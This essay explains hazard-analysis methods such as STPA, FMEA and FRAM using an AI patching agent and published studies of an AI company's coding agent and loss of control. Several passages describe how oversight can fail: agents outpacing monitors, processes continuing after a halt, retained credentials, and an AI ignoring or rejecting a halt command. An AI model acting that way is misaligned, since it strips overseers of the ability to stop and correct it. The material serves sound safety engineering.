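Suppose a company runs an online shop on 1,200 servers. An AI agent installs a security patch on four servers a minute, and an engineer can halt the agent. The patch closes a security flaw but also disables an old type of connection that the shop still uses to take payments, so each patched server stops taking payments. The monitoring software sounds an alarm when payments over the past half hour fall too low, which first happens after 30 minutes. The engineer halts the agent at once, but by then it has patched 4 × 30 = 120 servers.

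The patch, the agent, the monitoring software and the engineer all behaved as the company expected. Srivastava and Sah's formula leaves out such accidents. STPA can analyse this one because the analyst starts with the outcomes to avoid rather than the parts that might fail.

### Losses and hazards

The analyst first asks the people responsible for the shop which losses they want to prevent. In this example, the losses are customers being unable to pay and attackers stealing customers' data through the unpatched flaw.

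The next task is to list the hazards that could lead to these losses. Leveson and Thomas require a hazard to be a state of the whole system that its designers or operators can influence. "The patch has a bug" does not qualify, because it is a possible cause and would direct attention to one part too early. The shop's analyst might write:

- **H-1:** More than 10 servers run a patch that nobody has confirmed to work with the shop.
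- **H-2:** Any server still has a known security flaw a day after the patch becomes available.

The company has to choose the number 10 in H-1 itself, because STPA does not supply it. It might choose 10 because the remaining servers can take over the work of ten others but not eleven.

Inverting a hazard gives a *constraint*, a condition that the system must satisfy. For H-1, the constraint is that no more than 10 servers may run an unconfirmed patch. A second constraint is that if more than 10 do, the company must detect this and restore the old version. Leveson and Thomas advise against naming a technical solution at this stage, because the first one that comes to mind may not be the best.

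### The control structure

The analyst then draws a diagram of who controls what. The engineer is at the top, the agent in the middle and the servers at the bottom. Downward arrows show commands. The engineer can start or halt the agent, and the agent can install a patch or restore the old version. Upward arrows show feedback. The servers report to the agent whether each installation finished, and the monitoring software reports payments to the engineer.

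Even this small drawing shows that neither the agent nor the engineer has both the speed and the information needed to keep the number of affected servers below 10. The agent acts every 15 seconds but receives no information about payments, while the engineer receives that information half an hour late.

An arrow means only that someone can send a command or a report. The analyst later examines whether the command arrives, whether the agent obeys it and whether the report is true.

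### Unsafe control actions

An *unsafe control action* is a command that leads to a hazard in a particular context. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four ways this can happen, and the analyst checks every command on the drawing for each of them. The table shows this check for two of the commands.

| What goes wrong | The agent's command to install | The engineer's command to halt |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gives the command | The agent skips a server that attackers can reach | The engineer lets the agent continue after payments have stopped |
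| Someone gives it when it is unsafe | The agent patches an eleventh server before anyone has confirmed the patch | The engineer halts the agent while it is replacing a server's files |
| It comes too early, too late or out of order | The agent patches the shop before the database it depends on | The engineer halts the agent after it has patched more than 10 servers |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The agent stops partway through an installation | Does not apply, because halting is a single command |

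The context matters because a halt that is safe between installations is unsafe during one. It could leave a server with half its files replaced, which neither H-1 nor H-2 covers. When an unsafe action doesn't lead to any listed hazard, the analyst checks whether the list is incomplete. Here the list needs a third hazard, a server stuck between two versions.

Leveson and Thomas call the four categories provably complete. Completeness guarantees only that every unsafe command will fit somewhere in the table. The analyst still has to think of the contexts in which a command is unsafe, and the method would not have required anyone to consider the old payment connection.

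### Why the halt comes too late

Finally, the analyst looks for *loss scenarios*, which explain how an unsafe action could come about or how a safe command could fail to take effect. For the late halt, they might include:

- The engineer sees that payments are falling but needs a manager's approval to stop the agent.
- The alarm is late, and in the meantime the engineer's screen shows that every installation has succeeded.
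- The engineer sends the halt command in time, but it waits in a queue behind 40 installations.
- The agent receives the command and stops, but a program it started continues to install the patch.

Each scenario needs a different remedy. Speeding up approval does not fix a late alarm, and a faster alarm does not stop a program that keeps running after the agent has stopped. In the shop's accident, the alarm caused all of the delay, so training the engineer to react faster would not have saved any servers.

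When a fault repeats, the number of servers affected is the agent's speed multiplied by the time it takes to stop it. If the alarm takes 30 minutes and the engineer reacts instantly, the agent must patch no more than one server every three minutes to keep the number affected to 10. If the engineer needs another five minutes, the limit becomes one every three and a half minutes.

The other possible constraint is to patch servers in batches of 10 and start each batch only after the previous one has passed a health check, such as a test purchase on each server. This caps the harm at 10 servers without depending on the alarm. The table compares the designs, assuming the agent works through a batch at its normal speed and the engineer reacts instantly.

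| Design | Servers affected by the faulty patch | Time to install a good patch on all 1,200 servers |
|---|---|---|
| Four servers a minute, no check | 120 | 5 hours |
| One server every three minutes | 10 | 60 hours |
| Batches of 10, each followed by a five-minute check | 10 | 15 hours |
| Batches of 10, each followed by a 30-minute wait for the alarm | 10 | 65 hours |

Only the batches with a five-minute check avoid both H-1 and H-2. The slow, steady rate would protect the shop's payments but leave some servers open to attack for more than two days. An analyst who had listed only the first hazard might have recommended the slow rate.

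The rate limit also depends on the alarm delay, while the batch limit depends on the check testing the right thing. If a later change to the monitoring software means the alarm takes an hour, the same rate would affect 20 servers. If the check confirms only that a server is switched on, every batch will pass and the agent will have patched 40 servers when the alarm sounds. The company therefore needs to record why it chose each number and review the constraints when the monitoring or the shop changes.

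Software companies already use STPA on problems of this kind. Google's reliability engineers have adopted STAMP and use STPA for hazard analysis, according to an article published by USENIX, an association for computing professionals. Google says it applies STPA to systems made up entirely of software, to find risks that nobody was looking for. Google engineers also help to teach the method. In *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice* (Thomas, Klein and Holthaus, 2026), for example, workshop participants drew the control structure behind the response to a software outage.

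### Adapting STPA to AI products

The sums would be the same if the patching agent were an ordinary script, so they don't show whether STPA also suits systems that learn from data. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) investigated this in *From Silos to Systems* with three case studies: a model that warns doctors in the Netherlands of possible sepsis in premature babies, a system under development in Canada that learns how much insulin to give a person with diabetes, and the use of image generators to draw storyboards for videos. For each case they analysed three parts of the system's development or use, which gave nine control diagrams.

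PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems) is a guideline that adapts STPA to AI with few changes to its steps. The biggest change is in how analysts identify losses. An aircraft crash is clearly a loss, but people disagree about what counts as harm from an image generator, so PHASE directs analysts to published lists of AI harms, to regulations and to the people affected. In the storyboard case, the losses included creativity and diversity as well as reputation.

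PHASE also helps analysts decide where to draw the system's boundary. A developer chooses a model's training data and design, but does not directly choose what the model learns. A boundary around the model alone would contain little that anyone can control, so Rismani and colleagues drew theirs around activities such as collecting data, developing the model and using the product.

Who controls whom turned out to depend on how people use the product. The sepsis warning is feedback if doctors are free to ignore it, but in effect a command from the model if the hospital requires them to act on it. The software and its score on any accuracy test would be the same in both cases, but a false alarm would have different consequences.

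Missing feedback between teams was a common organisational problem across the three cases. For example, one group collects a dataset and another later trains a model on it, with no way to ask the first about errors. Rismani and colleagues say that PHASE helps analysts find such hazards that arise between parts of a system, consider social causes, trace each harm to someone who can prevent it, and update the analysis as the system changes.

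The trials give limited support to these claims. The lead researcher carried out the analyses, checked them against published work and consulted subject experts. Four graduate students then tried a draft of the guideline, and their comments made its wording clearer. That shows newcomers can follow PHASE, but nobody compared the hazards the students found with what they would have found using another method. None of the three cases involved an AI agent, and Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that a good analysis takes time and expertise.

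### A coding agent inside an AI company

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) showed how to apply the method to the most advanced AI systems. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) used it and two other methods to analyse an AI company's internal coding agent. They say that control is lost when people can no longer reliably limit, audit, reverse or halt an AI's changes in time to prevent serious harm. This definition also fits the patching agent, since its engineer could halt it but not in time.

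Carlucci and colleagues analysed a generic company, which they reconstructed from the safety policies and risk reports of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, together with laws and research. They assumed that the company already monitors its agents, reviews their code before using it and restricts what at least some of the agents can access, and they asked what could still go wrong.

They listed six losses:

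- intellectual property
- adherence to ethical standards and safety policies
- reputation
- revenue
- legal standing
- human control over the company's code and infrastructure

They derived eight hazards from these. The control structure has three controllers: a safety and security team, a software engineer and the coding agent. The safety and security team can halt the agent or replace its output with that of a more trusted model. The engineer can instruct the agent, halt it or change its permissions. The agent writes code and runs commands.

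One of the eight hazards is that the safeguards do not match the model's actual abilities or autonomy. This could happen if the company gave its staff a much faster model and left the monitoring as it was. The corresponding constraint is that safeguards must always be adequate for the model in use. If they are not, the company must notice and either strengthen them or limit the model to work that the existing safeguards cover.

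Carlucci and colleagues connect this hazard to an unsafe control action by the safety team, which orders a halt only after the agent has produced something harmful. They highlight two explanations. The team may know it should act but have to wait for a slow company decision procedure, or the warning may be delayed, queued or lost on its way to the team. Their full list also includes warnings buried in routine data and harmful output that other automated systems picked up before the halt, in which case stopping the agent would not stop the harm.

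The connection between the hazard and the late halt is weaker than it looks. In STPA an unsafe action is supposed to lead to the hazard, but here the inadequate safeguards, if anything, cause the late halt. The late halt fits better with another of the eight hazards, that the agent works faster than the company can detect a problem and intervene. The published table of unsafe actions does not connect the two, so an engineer who used it to find every cause of that hazard would miss one of the most obvious.

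The constraint for this better-fitting hazard also needs rewording, because it requires the delay in detecting and intervening to be "shorter than the AI system's operational velocity", which compares a time with a speed. Based on the patching example, it should probably require the number of actions per minute, multiplied by the delay in minutes, to stay below the number of harmful actions the company can tolerate. The backup constraint is clearer. If the agent outpaces its overseers, the company must slow it down, as the rate limit does, or hold its output until they catch up, as the batches do.

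Carlucci and colleagues put the delay before a person reviews a suspicious case at about 30 minutes, based on OpenAI's description of its monitoring. However, the 30 minutes start when the agent's session ends, and some sessions last hours or a whole day. A harmful action in the first minute of an eight-hour session might therefore wait almost eight and a half hours for a reviewer. At four servers a minute, the patching agent would have finished all 1,200 servers in five hours, well before that review. Companies block some risky actions immediately, so the long delay applies only to actions they don't block.

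For the seven commands in their control structure, the researchers identified 22 unsafe control actions. With the help of a language model they produced about 250 loss scenarios and grouped them into about 30 general types. (*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to an AI tool that assists with such work.) Several of the types would be useful to anyone designing a halt button:

- Processes that the agent started may continue after it stops.
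- An agent may keep its old permissions through a stored credential after an engineer has withdrawn them.
- A halt may interrupt the agent between deleting something and replacing it.
- A false alarm may make staff less willing to use the button next time.

Carlucci and colleagues list no unsafe action in their table under the heading "stopped too soon or applied too long". A different analyst might have put permissions there, since a temporary permission that nobody withdraws lasts too long. The table covers the same problem under permissions that the engineer changes too late or not at all, so the analysis probably misses little by leaving the heading empty. Carlucci and colleagues say that other analysts would plausibly draw a different structure and list different hazards. They have not confirmed that any of their hazards occurs in a real company. They also do not rank the hazards, because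 that would take records of incidents and workloads that companies keep private.

### Classifying the causes of lost control

Loss scenarios are hard to find from scratch, so *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) lists prompts, sorted by the part of the control loop where things go wrong. The table gives one cause for each part and shows how it might appear in the patching example.

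| Part of the control loop | One cause of lost control | In the patching example |
|---|---|---|
| How the controller decides | The AI acts faster than the controller can respond | The agent patches a server every 15 seconds, and the engineer hears of a problem after 30 minutes |
| What the controller believes | The controller overestimates what the AI can do | The engineer thinks the agent tests payments, but it checks only that the installation finished |
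| The controlled process | The AI ranks its goals differently from how its designers intended | The agent puts the patching deadline above a command to halt |
| The channels for commands and feedback | The AI treats its controller as an impostor | The agent rejects the halt command as a possible attack |

Barrett and colleagues say that a controller that is too slow to react may have to predict what the AI will do, and that such predictions may be poor. The batch limit in the patching example partly avoids this problem, because the company needs to know how many faulty servers it can tolerate, but not which fault will occur. Such a limit works for actions that people can count and divide into small steps, but it would not help with a single disastrous action.

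The list also includes causes that have little to do with technology. A company may know that it should switch a system off but depend on it too much to do so. It may also relax a safeguard after a quiet period because it mistakes luck for evidence that the safeguard was unnecessary. If one patch in 50 has a serious fault, the chance that ten patches in a row are fine is 0.98^10, or about 82%, so a company that dropped its health checks after ten good patches would have learned very little about the risk.

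Barrett and colleagues deliberately studied a simple case, in which people control a working system that contains AI. They left out interactions between several AI agents, AI that helps the controller, and hostile people. They tried the prompts on one invented example, an intelligence agency whose agent scans chat messages for bomb threats, and report that many applied. Because they wrote both the prompts and the example, this shows that the list of prompts is usable, but not that it finds causes other analysts would miss. They do not claim that the list is complete or better than the alternatives. Their work is also not independent of the analysis by Carlucci and colleagues, since Sean Fillingham worked on both.

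### Whether STPA makes systems safer

Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison, STPA found all the causes that older methods had found, and many more, at a much lower cost. They report that in some cases the analysts weren't told that the system had already had an accident, and only STPA found the cause. This is a good kind of test because the analysts could not work backwards from the answer. But Leveson and Thomas developed STPA themselves, and their handbook refers readers to workshop presentations for the details of the comparisons.

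A small independent experiment supports the claim that STPA is thorough, but not that it saves time. In *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016), 21 students at the University of Stuttgart used STPA and two older methods to find safety requirements for software. STPA was the most effective but took the longest. Some of its advantage may come from the extra time, and students who had just learned a method in a tutorial may not use it as experienced engineers would.

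A bigger worry is how much the result depends on the analyst. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) points out that analysts with different perspectives draw different control structures, and that the structure significantly affects what they find. The researchers expect a standard starting diagram and a minimum checklist to reduce the variation, but did not test this. In the patching example, an analyst who added the patch's supplier to the drawing would ask why nobody had told the supplier about the old payment connection, a question that a drawing with only an engineer, an agent and servers would never prompt.

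Companies can reduce this weakness by having several people do the analysis separately and then combining their results. Dallat and Salmon, in *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*, found that individuals performed poorly with a related method, but that pooling their results made them much more valid. Experts also judged that some apparent false alarms might be real risks, so the experts' answer key may be incomplete, which makes such tests hard to score. Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, in *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?*, studied methods for investigating accidents, including one based on STAMP, and concluded that these methods need more evidence before people can use them with confidence.

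The AI studies are all demonstrations by analysts. They show that STPA can find plausible hazards in AI systems, many of which a test of the model alone would miss. None of them shows that using STPA reduced accidents in an AI system. A long list of scenarios doesn't prove that a system is safer either, since a company that receives 250 scenarios without being told which are likely may fix the wrong ones first.

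A company with many similar services could test the method directly by applying STPA to a random half of them and comparing the number of accidents in the two groups over the next year. If each service normally had one serious outage a year, outages occurred at random, and STPA halved their rate, the company would need about 47 services in each group for a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. If each service normally had a serious outage only once in ten years, the company would need about 470 in each group.

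## Other methods of hazard analysis, and how the methods compare

STPA is one of more than 100 safety analysis methods used in industry, according to *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques*, although analysts regularly apply only a few. Some of the others are quicker than STPA, and some produce probabilities, which STPA does not.

### Fault trees and shared causes

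To draw a *fault tree*, an analyst starts with an unwanted event and works down to the failures that could cause it. Branches meet at an AND where several failures must happen together, and at an OR where one is enough. Bell Laboratories developed the method in the early 1960s for the Minuteman missile. The method requires a description of the design and produces a list of the smallest combinations of failures that would cause the event. Given a probability for each failure, the analyst can also calculate a probability for the event. The tree leaves out accidents in which nothing fails and any cause the analyst did not think of.

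Suppose the patching agent, which updates an online shop's 1,200 servers, works in batches with a health check after each one. A patch that stops payments will reach every server only if the health check misses the fault and the payment alarm also fails. If the check misses one such fault in 100 and the alarm fails one time in 50, both fail for one faulty patch in 5,000:

*P(both fail) = 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002*

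This multiplication is correct only if the two failures are independent. Suppose the check and the alarm both read the same payment log, and that for one faulty patch in 200 the log goes on showing old, successful payments. The check still misses one fault in 100 overall, and the alarm still fails one time in 50, but now:

*P(both fail) = 0.005 + 0.995 × 0.0050 × 0.0151 ≈ 0.0051*

The 0.005 is the chance that an error in the log makes both safeguards fail, and the rest is the chance that the log works and the safeguards fail for separate reasons. The total is about 1 in 200, or 25 times the first answer. Testing the check and the alarm separately would not reveal the difference, because neither has become less reliable.

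An analyst who knows about the log can add it to the tree as a single cause. In *Assessment of Hazard Analysis Methods for Nuclear Power Cyber Security*, Turner, Wheeler and colleagues warn that backup equipment in a power plant may contain the same digital controllers as the main equipment and share its network. They also describe a fault tree for a plant's water system in which any of eight pairs of digital faults could stop the system without any mechanical failure or human error.

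### FMEA, HAZOP and bow-ties

In *failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA), the analyst lists a system's components and writes down how each could fail, why, and with what effect. The result is a table, usually with a risk score for each failure, calculated by multiplying ratings for its severity, its likelihood and how hard it is to detect. On five-point scales, a patch installation that stops halfway might score 4 × 2 × 3 = 24 out of 125. The scores can be misleading because a rare catastrophe (5 × 1 × 3 = 15) can rank below a common nuisance that is hard to detect (1 × 5 × 4 = 20). FMEA also misses combinations of failures, because the analyst considers each failure separately.

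A *hazard and operability study* (HAZOP) starts from a description of what each part of a process should do. A team applies guide words such as "no", "more", "late" and "reverse" to each part, and lists the causes and consequences of every deviation. Applying "more" to the agent's installations might lead the team to ask what happens if the agent patches two batches at once. As Turner and colleagues point out, the team doesn't analyse the combined effects of several failures, and in a highly connected system a deviation in one place may have its cause elsewhere. HAZOP also depends on knowing what counts as a deviation. The team might miss a failure like the shop's, where every installation went as intended but the patch disabled the old payment connection.

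In a *bow-tie diagram*, the analyst puts one dangerous event, such as a faulty patch on more than ten servers, in the middle. Possible causes go on the left and possible consequences on the right, with safeguards drawn across the lines that connect them to the event. The health check would be on the left, and restoring the old version on the right. The diagram makes a cause with no safeguard easy to see, but it can hide the fact that two safeguards depend on the same log.

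Carlucci and colleagues considered all four methods for their study of an AI company's coding agent but decided against them. They objected that fault trees and bow-ties need a clear triggering event, which a gradual loss of control may not have. If reviewers read the agent's code a little less carefully each month, there is no obvious event to put in the middle of the diagram. The objection is weaker for an accident with a clear beginning, such as the faulty patch.

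### Estimating probabilities for AI risks

*Probabilistic risk assessment* extends the arithmetic of fault trees to whole accidents. Analysts break a loss into pathways, each a series of steps that have to happen for the loss to occur. They estimate the probability of every step, from records where they have them and from expert judgement where they don't, and give a range for each estimate. For the faulty patch, the estimates might look like this:

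| Step | Best estimate | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| The patch has a fault that stops payments | 1 in 50 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 25 |
| The health check misses the fault | 1 in 100 | 1 in 300 to 1 in 33 |
| The alarm fails | 1 in 50 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 25 |
| All three happen | 1 in 250,000 | About 1 in 1.1 million to 1 in 57,000 |

The last range assumes that errors in the three estimates are unrelated and therefore partly cancel out. If the experts were too optimistic about every step, the probability could be as high as 1 in 21,000.

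Numbers like these help a company decide which risks to address first. If another pathway, in which the agent deletes the shop's backups, has a probability of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 and would cause similar losses, it deserves attention first, even though nobody knows the probability of either pathway precisely. The company can also compare remedies by how much risk they remove for their cost. A company that refuses to estimate probabilities still has to decide what to fix first, but written estimates let other people see the reasons for the decision and dispute them.

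But the ranges cover only uncertainty about the numbers in the table. If the check and the alarm rely on the same misleading log, as in the fault tree, the probability is about 1 in 10,000, which is higher than the most pessimistic combination of estimates gives. An expert asked about each step separately would have no reason to mention the log.

Carlucci and colleagues argue that the whole procedure does not work for loss of control over an AI system. They contrast loss of control with cyberattacks, for which analysts have a standard catalogue of the steps attackers take and decades of records. Analysts have not agreed on the steps that lead to loss of control, and they have no catastrophic case from which to calculate a rate. Tests of how models tend to behave are also too immature to supply the missing probabilities.

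A record of no catastrophes provides very little information. If ten companies had each run such agents for two years without a catastrophe, the true rate could still be as high as about one per company every seven years, at the 95% confidence level.

Records of smaller events are more useful. Carlucci and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that monitoring of its internal coding agents produced about 1,000 moderately serious alerts in five months. At that rate, about 200 a month, a company can estimate how often a pathway begins, and perhaps how often the next safeguard stops it. The objection is therefore strong against a single probability of catastrophe but much weaker against estimates of limited, repeated failures such as bad patches.

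### FRAM and ordinary variation

The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) is designed for accidents that develop without any particular failure. The analyst describes the work as a set of linked activities, called functions, and considers how the ordinary variation in each one affects the others. A function has up to six aspects. For the review of an agent's code, they might be:

| Aspect | Meaning | In code review |
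|---|---|---|
| Input | What starts the function, or what it transforms | A proposed change to the code |
| Output | The result | Approved code |
| Precondition | What must be true before it starts | The automatic tests are running |
| Resource | What it uses | The reviewer's time |
| Control | What regulates it | The company's review rules |
| Time | Limits on when it happens | The release schedule |

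Two functions are linked when the output of one becomes an aspect of another, such as its input. For example, a developer's vague instruction is a poor input for the agent, which then produces a change that takes longer to review. Each person may be working acceptably, but a hurried reviewer who gets an unclear change late on a Friday may approve it, even though no single weakness would have let it through.

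Carlucci and colleagues applied FRAM to their coding agent with six functions: instructing the agent, writing the code, reviewing and releasing it, monitoring the agent, providing computers, and setting the rules. They found four patterns in which well-designed controls could stop working.

In the first, the controls weaken together. The people who set the rules are under constant pressure to speed up work and reduce false alarms. They grant exceptions to the limits on the agent's access and drop monitoring rules that have never caught anything, while each reviewer gets more changes to review. Suppose three independent checks each miss 10% of errors, so that one error in 1,000 gets past them all. If each check weakens until it misses 20%, eight in 1,000 get through. A manager who looks at one check at a time would see its misses double and not notice that the number of errors getting past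 all three has grown eightfold.

In the second pattern, the agent's behaviour changes suddenly because the company replaces the model behind it, but the monitoring thresholds are still set for the old model. This could happen if staff get access to a new model before anyone has updated the monitors.

The third pattern develops over months. The agent reads the company's existing code before it writes more, and a growing share of that code is its own. Suppose it wrongly treats the shop's old payment connection as obsolete and writes tests that don't cover that connection. A later change that breaks the connection will pass those tests, and a reviewer who compares the change with the surrounding code will see nothing unusual.

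In the fourth pattern, the reviewer reads the agent's explanation before or alongside the code, and checks whether the code does what the explanation claims instead of judging the code independently. Carlucci and colleagues argue that this affects careful reviewers as well as hurried ones. They did not test the claim, but a company could do so by planting errors and showing half its reviewers the explanation only after they gave a verdict.

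The evidence for all four patterns is thin, because FRAM is meant for studying work as people actually do it, and Carlucci and colleagues had only public documents. They also had to override the method's usual assumption that technology varies little, since an AI agent's output varies about as much as a person's. They dropped two other patterns, one because the company's assumed safeguards made it unrealistic and the other because it was ordinary software quality management. A company could check for the first pattern by tracking the number and age of its access exceptions, the number of changes per reviewer, and how long someone takes to intervene after an alert.

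### STECA and gaps in the plan

FRAM works best on an organisation already running. Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) suits an earlier stage, when there is only a *concept of operations*, a description of who will control the system, what they may do and what information they will receive. The analyst turns this description into a control structure like STPA's and looks for missing pieces. If the shop wrote only that "the agent will be halted if payments fall", the analyst would ask who halts it and how that person learns that payments have fallen.

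AI companies do not publish such a plan, so Carlucci and colleagues assembled one from the public documents they had used for their STPA. They found about 50 gaps and points to check across 21 control relationships. The documents describe monitoring and access limits in some detail, and most of the questions about these measures concern whether they are sufficient, such as whether reviewers can keep up with the volume of code.

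The larger gaps are in assigning responsibility. The documents describe four actions without saying who should carry them out: maintaining the rules on what the model can access, assessing catastrophic risk, reporting incidents to the regulator, and pausing or restricting a model that people no longer trust. They also describe four kinds of technical limit on the agent without saying who writes the policy for each. If nobody has that job, each exception may look reasonable on its own, and nobody will assess their combined effect.

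Carlucci and colleagues also report that one named officer may expand deployment by allowing temporary internal use before a full audit, while no counterpart has the authority to restrict it. Their list of control relationships partly contradicts this, because it gives the same officer the power to "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment. This leaves a narrower but still important finding, that the documents do not say who would pause or restrict a model already in use.

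Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that a gap in public documents may not exist inside a company. Their analysis could also miss gaps at individual companies, because they combined material from several of them. The combined plan could include a safeguard that only one company describes, even if the others lack it.

### Two methods on the same system

Each of these methods produces a list of hazards, so a company choosing between them needs to know how much the lists differ. Researchers have compared the lists by applying two or more methods to the same system.

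*Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) studied a London service that monitors patients on the blood thinner warfarin. Five staff used a version of FMEA adapted for health care. Five others with similar jobs used the Structured What If Technique (SWIFT), a faster method in which a team asks what would happen if each step went wrong. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) analysed a system that warns drivers of a collision and brakes if they do not respond. The table compares the results of both studies with those of the Stuttgart experiment, in which 21 students analysed train doors, anti-lock brakes and a collision-warning system for aircraft.

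| Study | What each method found | Overlap | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potts and colleagues | FMEA 72 risks, SWIFT 61 | 16 of the FMEA risks and 17 of the SWIFT risks had a full match | FMEA 6 hours, SWIFT 2 hours |
| Sulaman and colleagues | FMEA 21 hazards, STPA 22 | 13 of the FMEA hazards matched 11 of the STPA hazards | Finding causes was "moderate" with FMEA, "hard" with STPA |
| *A controlled experiment* | STPA 44% of all listed requirements, FMEA 33%, fault trees 23% | Cannot be worked out from these shares | STPA 116 minutes, FMEA 94, fault trees 88 |

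The clinic's two lists had little in common. Of the 12 risks that the FMEA group rated most serious, none had a full match on the SWIFT list, and seven, including recording the wrong dose, had no match at all. From the overlap, Potts and colleagues estimated that the service had about 190 risks, which would mean that the two groups together missed about 80. As with the incident databases, shared sources could make this estimate too low, since both groups worked from the same diagram with the same facilitators.

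Both groups also missed problems the clinic already knew about. Earlier investigations had identified communication with family doctors as a main source of danger, but the diagram covered only the clinic's own work. An analysis of OpenAI's research agent that covered only OpenAI's systems would likewise have left out the Medicare portal.

SWIFT took a third as long as FMEA and identified 85% as many risks, so it took less time per risk. But the FMEA group also scored its risks and decided which ones needed further work, and nine of the ten participants thought their session was too short.

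The two lists for the collision-avoidance system had more in common. Sulaman and colleagues report 13 shared hazards, though their own matching links these to only 11 on the STPA list, because the FMEA list splits two of them. The differences still mattered, because only the STPA list included automatic braking when there was no need to brake, and only the FMEA list included a failure to switch between automatic and manual braking, which scored 80 out of 125. The two methods found about the same number of software hazards, contrary to what advocates of STPA might expect, but the STPA analysis described causes in more detail, especially delayed or missing signals.

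Sulaman and colleagues describe a scale on which a detection score of 5 means that existing controls are very likely to catch the fault. Multiplying by that score would make easily caught faults look more urgent. This may only be a mistake in the description, but anyone who copied the scale would rank the hazards wrongly.

The students' results favour STPA more than the times suggest. Per hour of work, the STPA groups listed about 23% of the requirements, the FMEA groups 21% and the fault-tree groups 16%. The STPA groups also nearly ran out of time in their two-hour sessions, so they might have found more with longer. However, the three methods' overall shares add up to 100%, which implies that a requirement on two lists was counted twice. The shares therefore measure only the length of each list, not how much the lists overlapped.

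None of these studies cleanly separates the effect of the method from the effect of the people using it. In the vehicle study, one researcher did the STPA and another, with 20 years in industry, did the FMEA. Potts and colleagues cite an earlier test in which two groups both used FMEA on the same hospital process and identified only a few risks in common. Some of the differences found between methods are therefore probably due to the teams.

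Other comparisons give less detail. Leveson and others applied STPA to an aircraft wheel brake used as the worked example in ARP 4761, a guideline for assessing aircraft safety. *A controlled experiment* reports that STPA found hazards the guideline's process omitted, particularly in software, human factors and operations. A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761* (2014) was wary of generalising from this result. That caution is reasonable, because a worked example is meant to teach a method and may be less thorough than a real analysis.

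*Empirical studies of methods for safety and security co-analysis of autonomous boat* (2018) reports that STPA, combined with a version of it for security, could take longer than a method derived from FMEA but reveal more hazards. Sun, Li and Zio (2022), in *Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods*, considered all four methods for automatic emergency braking and discussed combining them. Turner and colleagues suggest that analysts use a fault tree to decide where a full STPA is worth the tedious work of examining every command, and use FMEA to study individual components.

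### Comparisons for AI agents

Carlucci and colleagues offer a partial comparison for AI agents, having applied STECA, STPA and FRAM to the same coding agent. They found the problem of slow monitoring with all three methods. Using STECA, they questioned whether a 30-minute delay before human review was short enough for an agent that works so fast. Using STPA, they identified that a halt could come too late, and using FRAM, they found that the monitor's warning might arrive after the company had already released the code.

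They conclude that the methods complement each other. This is plausible, but they did not count how many findings overlapped or compare the hours each method took. All four FRAM patterns lead to hazards that were already on the STPA list, so FRAM added new routes to known hazards but no new hazards. The same team did all three analyses, with help from language models, which may have made the results more alike than separate teams' results would have been.

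Carlucci and colleagues recommend running STECA first, then STPA, then FRAM, so that each analysis can build on the one before. But they ran the three in parallel, so the order is untested.

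## What greater autonomy does to hazard analysis

Engineers developed these methods for machines with a short list of commands, a known design and a person in charge. AI agents fit that description less well as their autonomy grows. The table compares two agents that could maintain the online shop's 1,200 servers. One only installs approved patches, while the other keeps the servers running by whatever means it chooses.

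| What the analyst relies on | Patching agent | Maintenance agent |
|---|---|---|
| A complete list of possible actions | It installs a patch or restores the old version | It writes and runs its own programs |
| Knowledge of how the controller decides | It takes the next server on a list | It weighs logs, instructions and its own notes in a way nobody can trace |
| A machine that varies little | It follows the same steps every time | It restarts a slow server one day and rewrites its settings the next |
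| A system that stays as it was | The same software runs for years | A new model replaces the old one every few months |
| A person above the machine | An engineer starts and halts it | A second agent approves its work, and the engineer reads a weekly summary |

### Limits on effects instead of actions

An analyst using STPA checks each command for four ways it could be unsafe, so the patching agent's two commands need eight checks. "Run a program" is a single command, but four checks cannot cover everything a program might do.

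A limit can restrict an agent's effects without listing every action that could cause them. For example, "No more than 10 servers may run software that nobody has confirmed" applies whether the agent uses the installer, writes a script or copies the files one by one. STPA already produces limits of this kind because its hazards are states of the system. To enforce this limit, the company needs a mechanism that counts the servers running unconfirmed software and can stop it from running on an eleventh.

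*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to a calendar agent with three tools, which list events, change an event and send an email. Three tools allow 59,049 different sequences of ten calls. In the paper's example, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and mentions the treatment in its email to colleagues, using only calls it had permission to make.

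The researchers used an adapted STPA to derive the rule that details of an event must not reach anyone who isn't attending it. A second rule requires an email to every attendee after each change. Software outside the agent would check each call before it runs, then block it, allow it or ask the user. The researchers tested the rules in a mathematical model of the agent, using a program that tries every sequence up to a fixed length. The program quickly found leaks when the rules were left out, but found none when they were applied.

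They had not yet built the enforcement software for a real agent. The guarantee also depends on correct labels, so if the calendar wrongly labels the appointment as public, the rule allows the agent to send it. An agent that can run its own code might also send the email without using the email tool, so the company would have to enforce the rule at the network connection.

### Guards outside the model

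In STPA, an analyst describes how each controller chooses its commands. Nobody can do this in detail for a large learned model. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, consider this a basic obstacle to showing that such a system is safe. The most critical conventional systems have to fail less than once in a billion uses, which testing alone can't establish. At 1,800 decisions an hour, the electricity supplier's agent would have to run for about 190 years without a failure to demonstrate that rate with 95% confidence. For conventional systems, engineers also rely on an almost complete understanding of the design, which they cannot have for a learned model.

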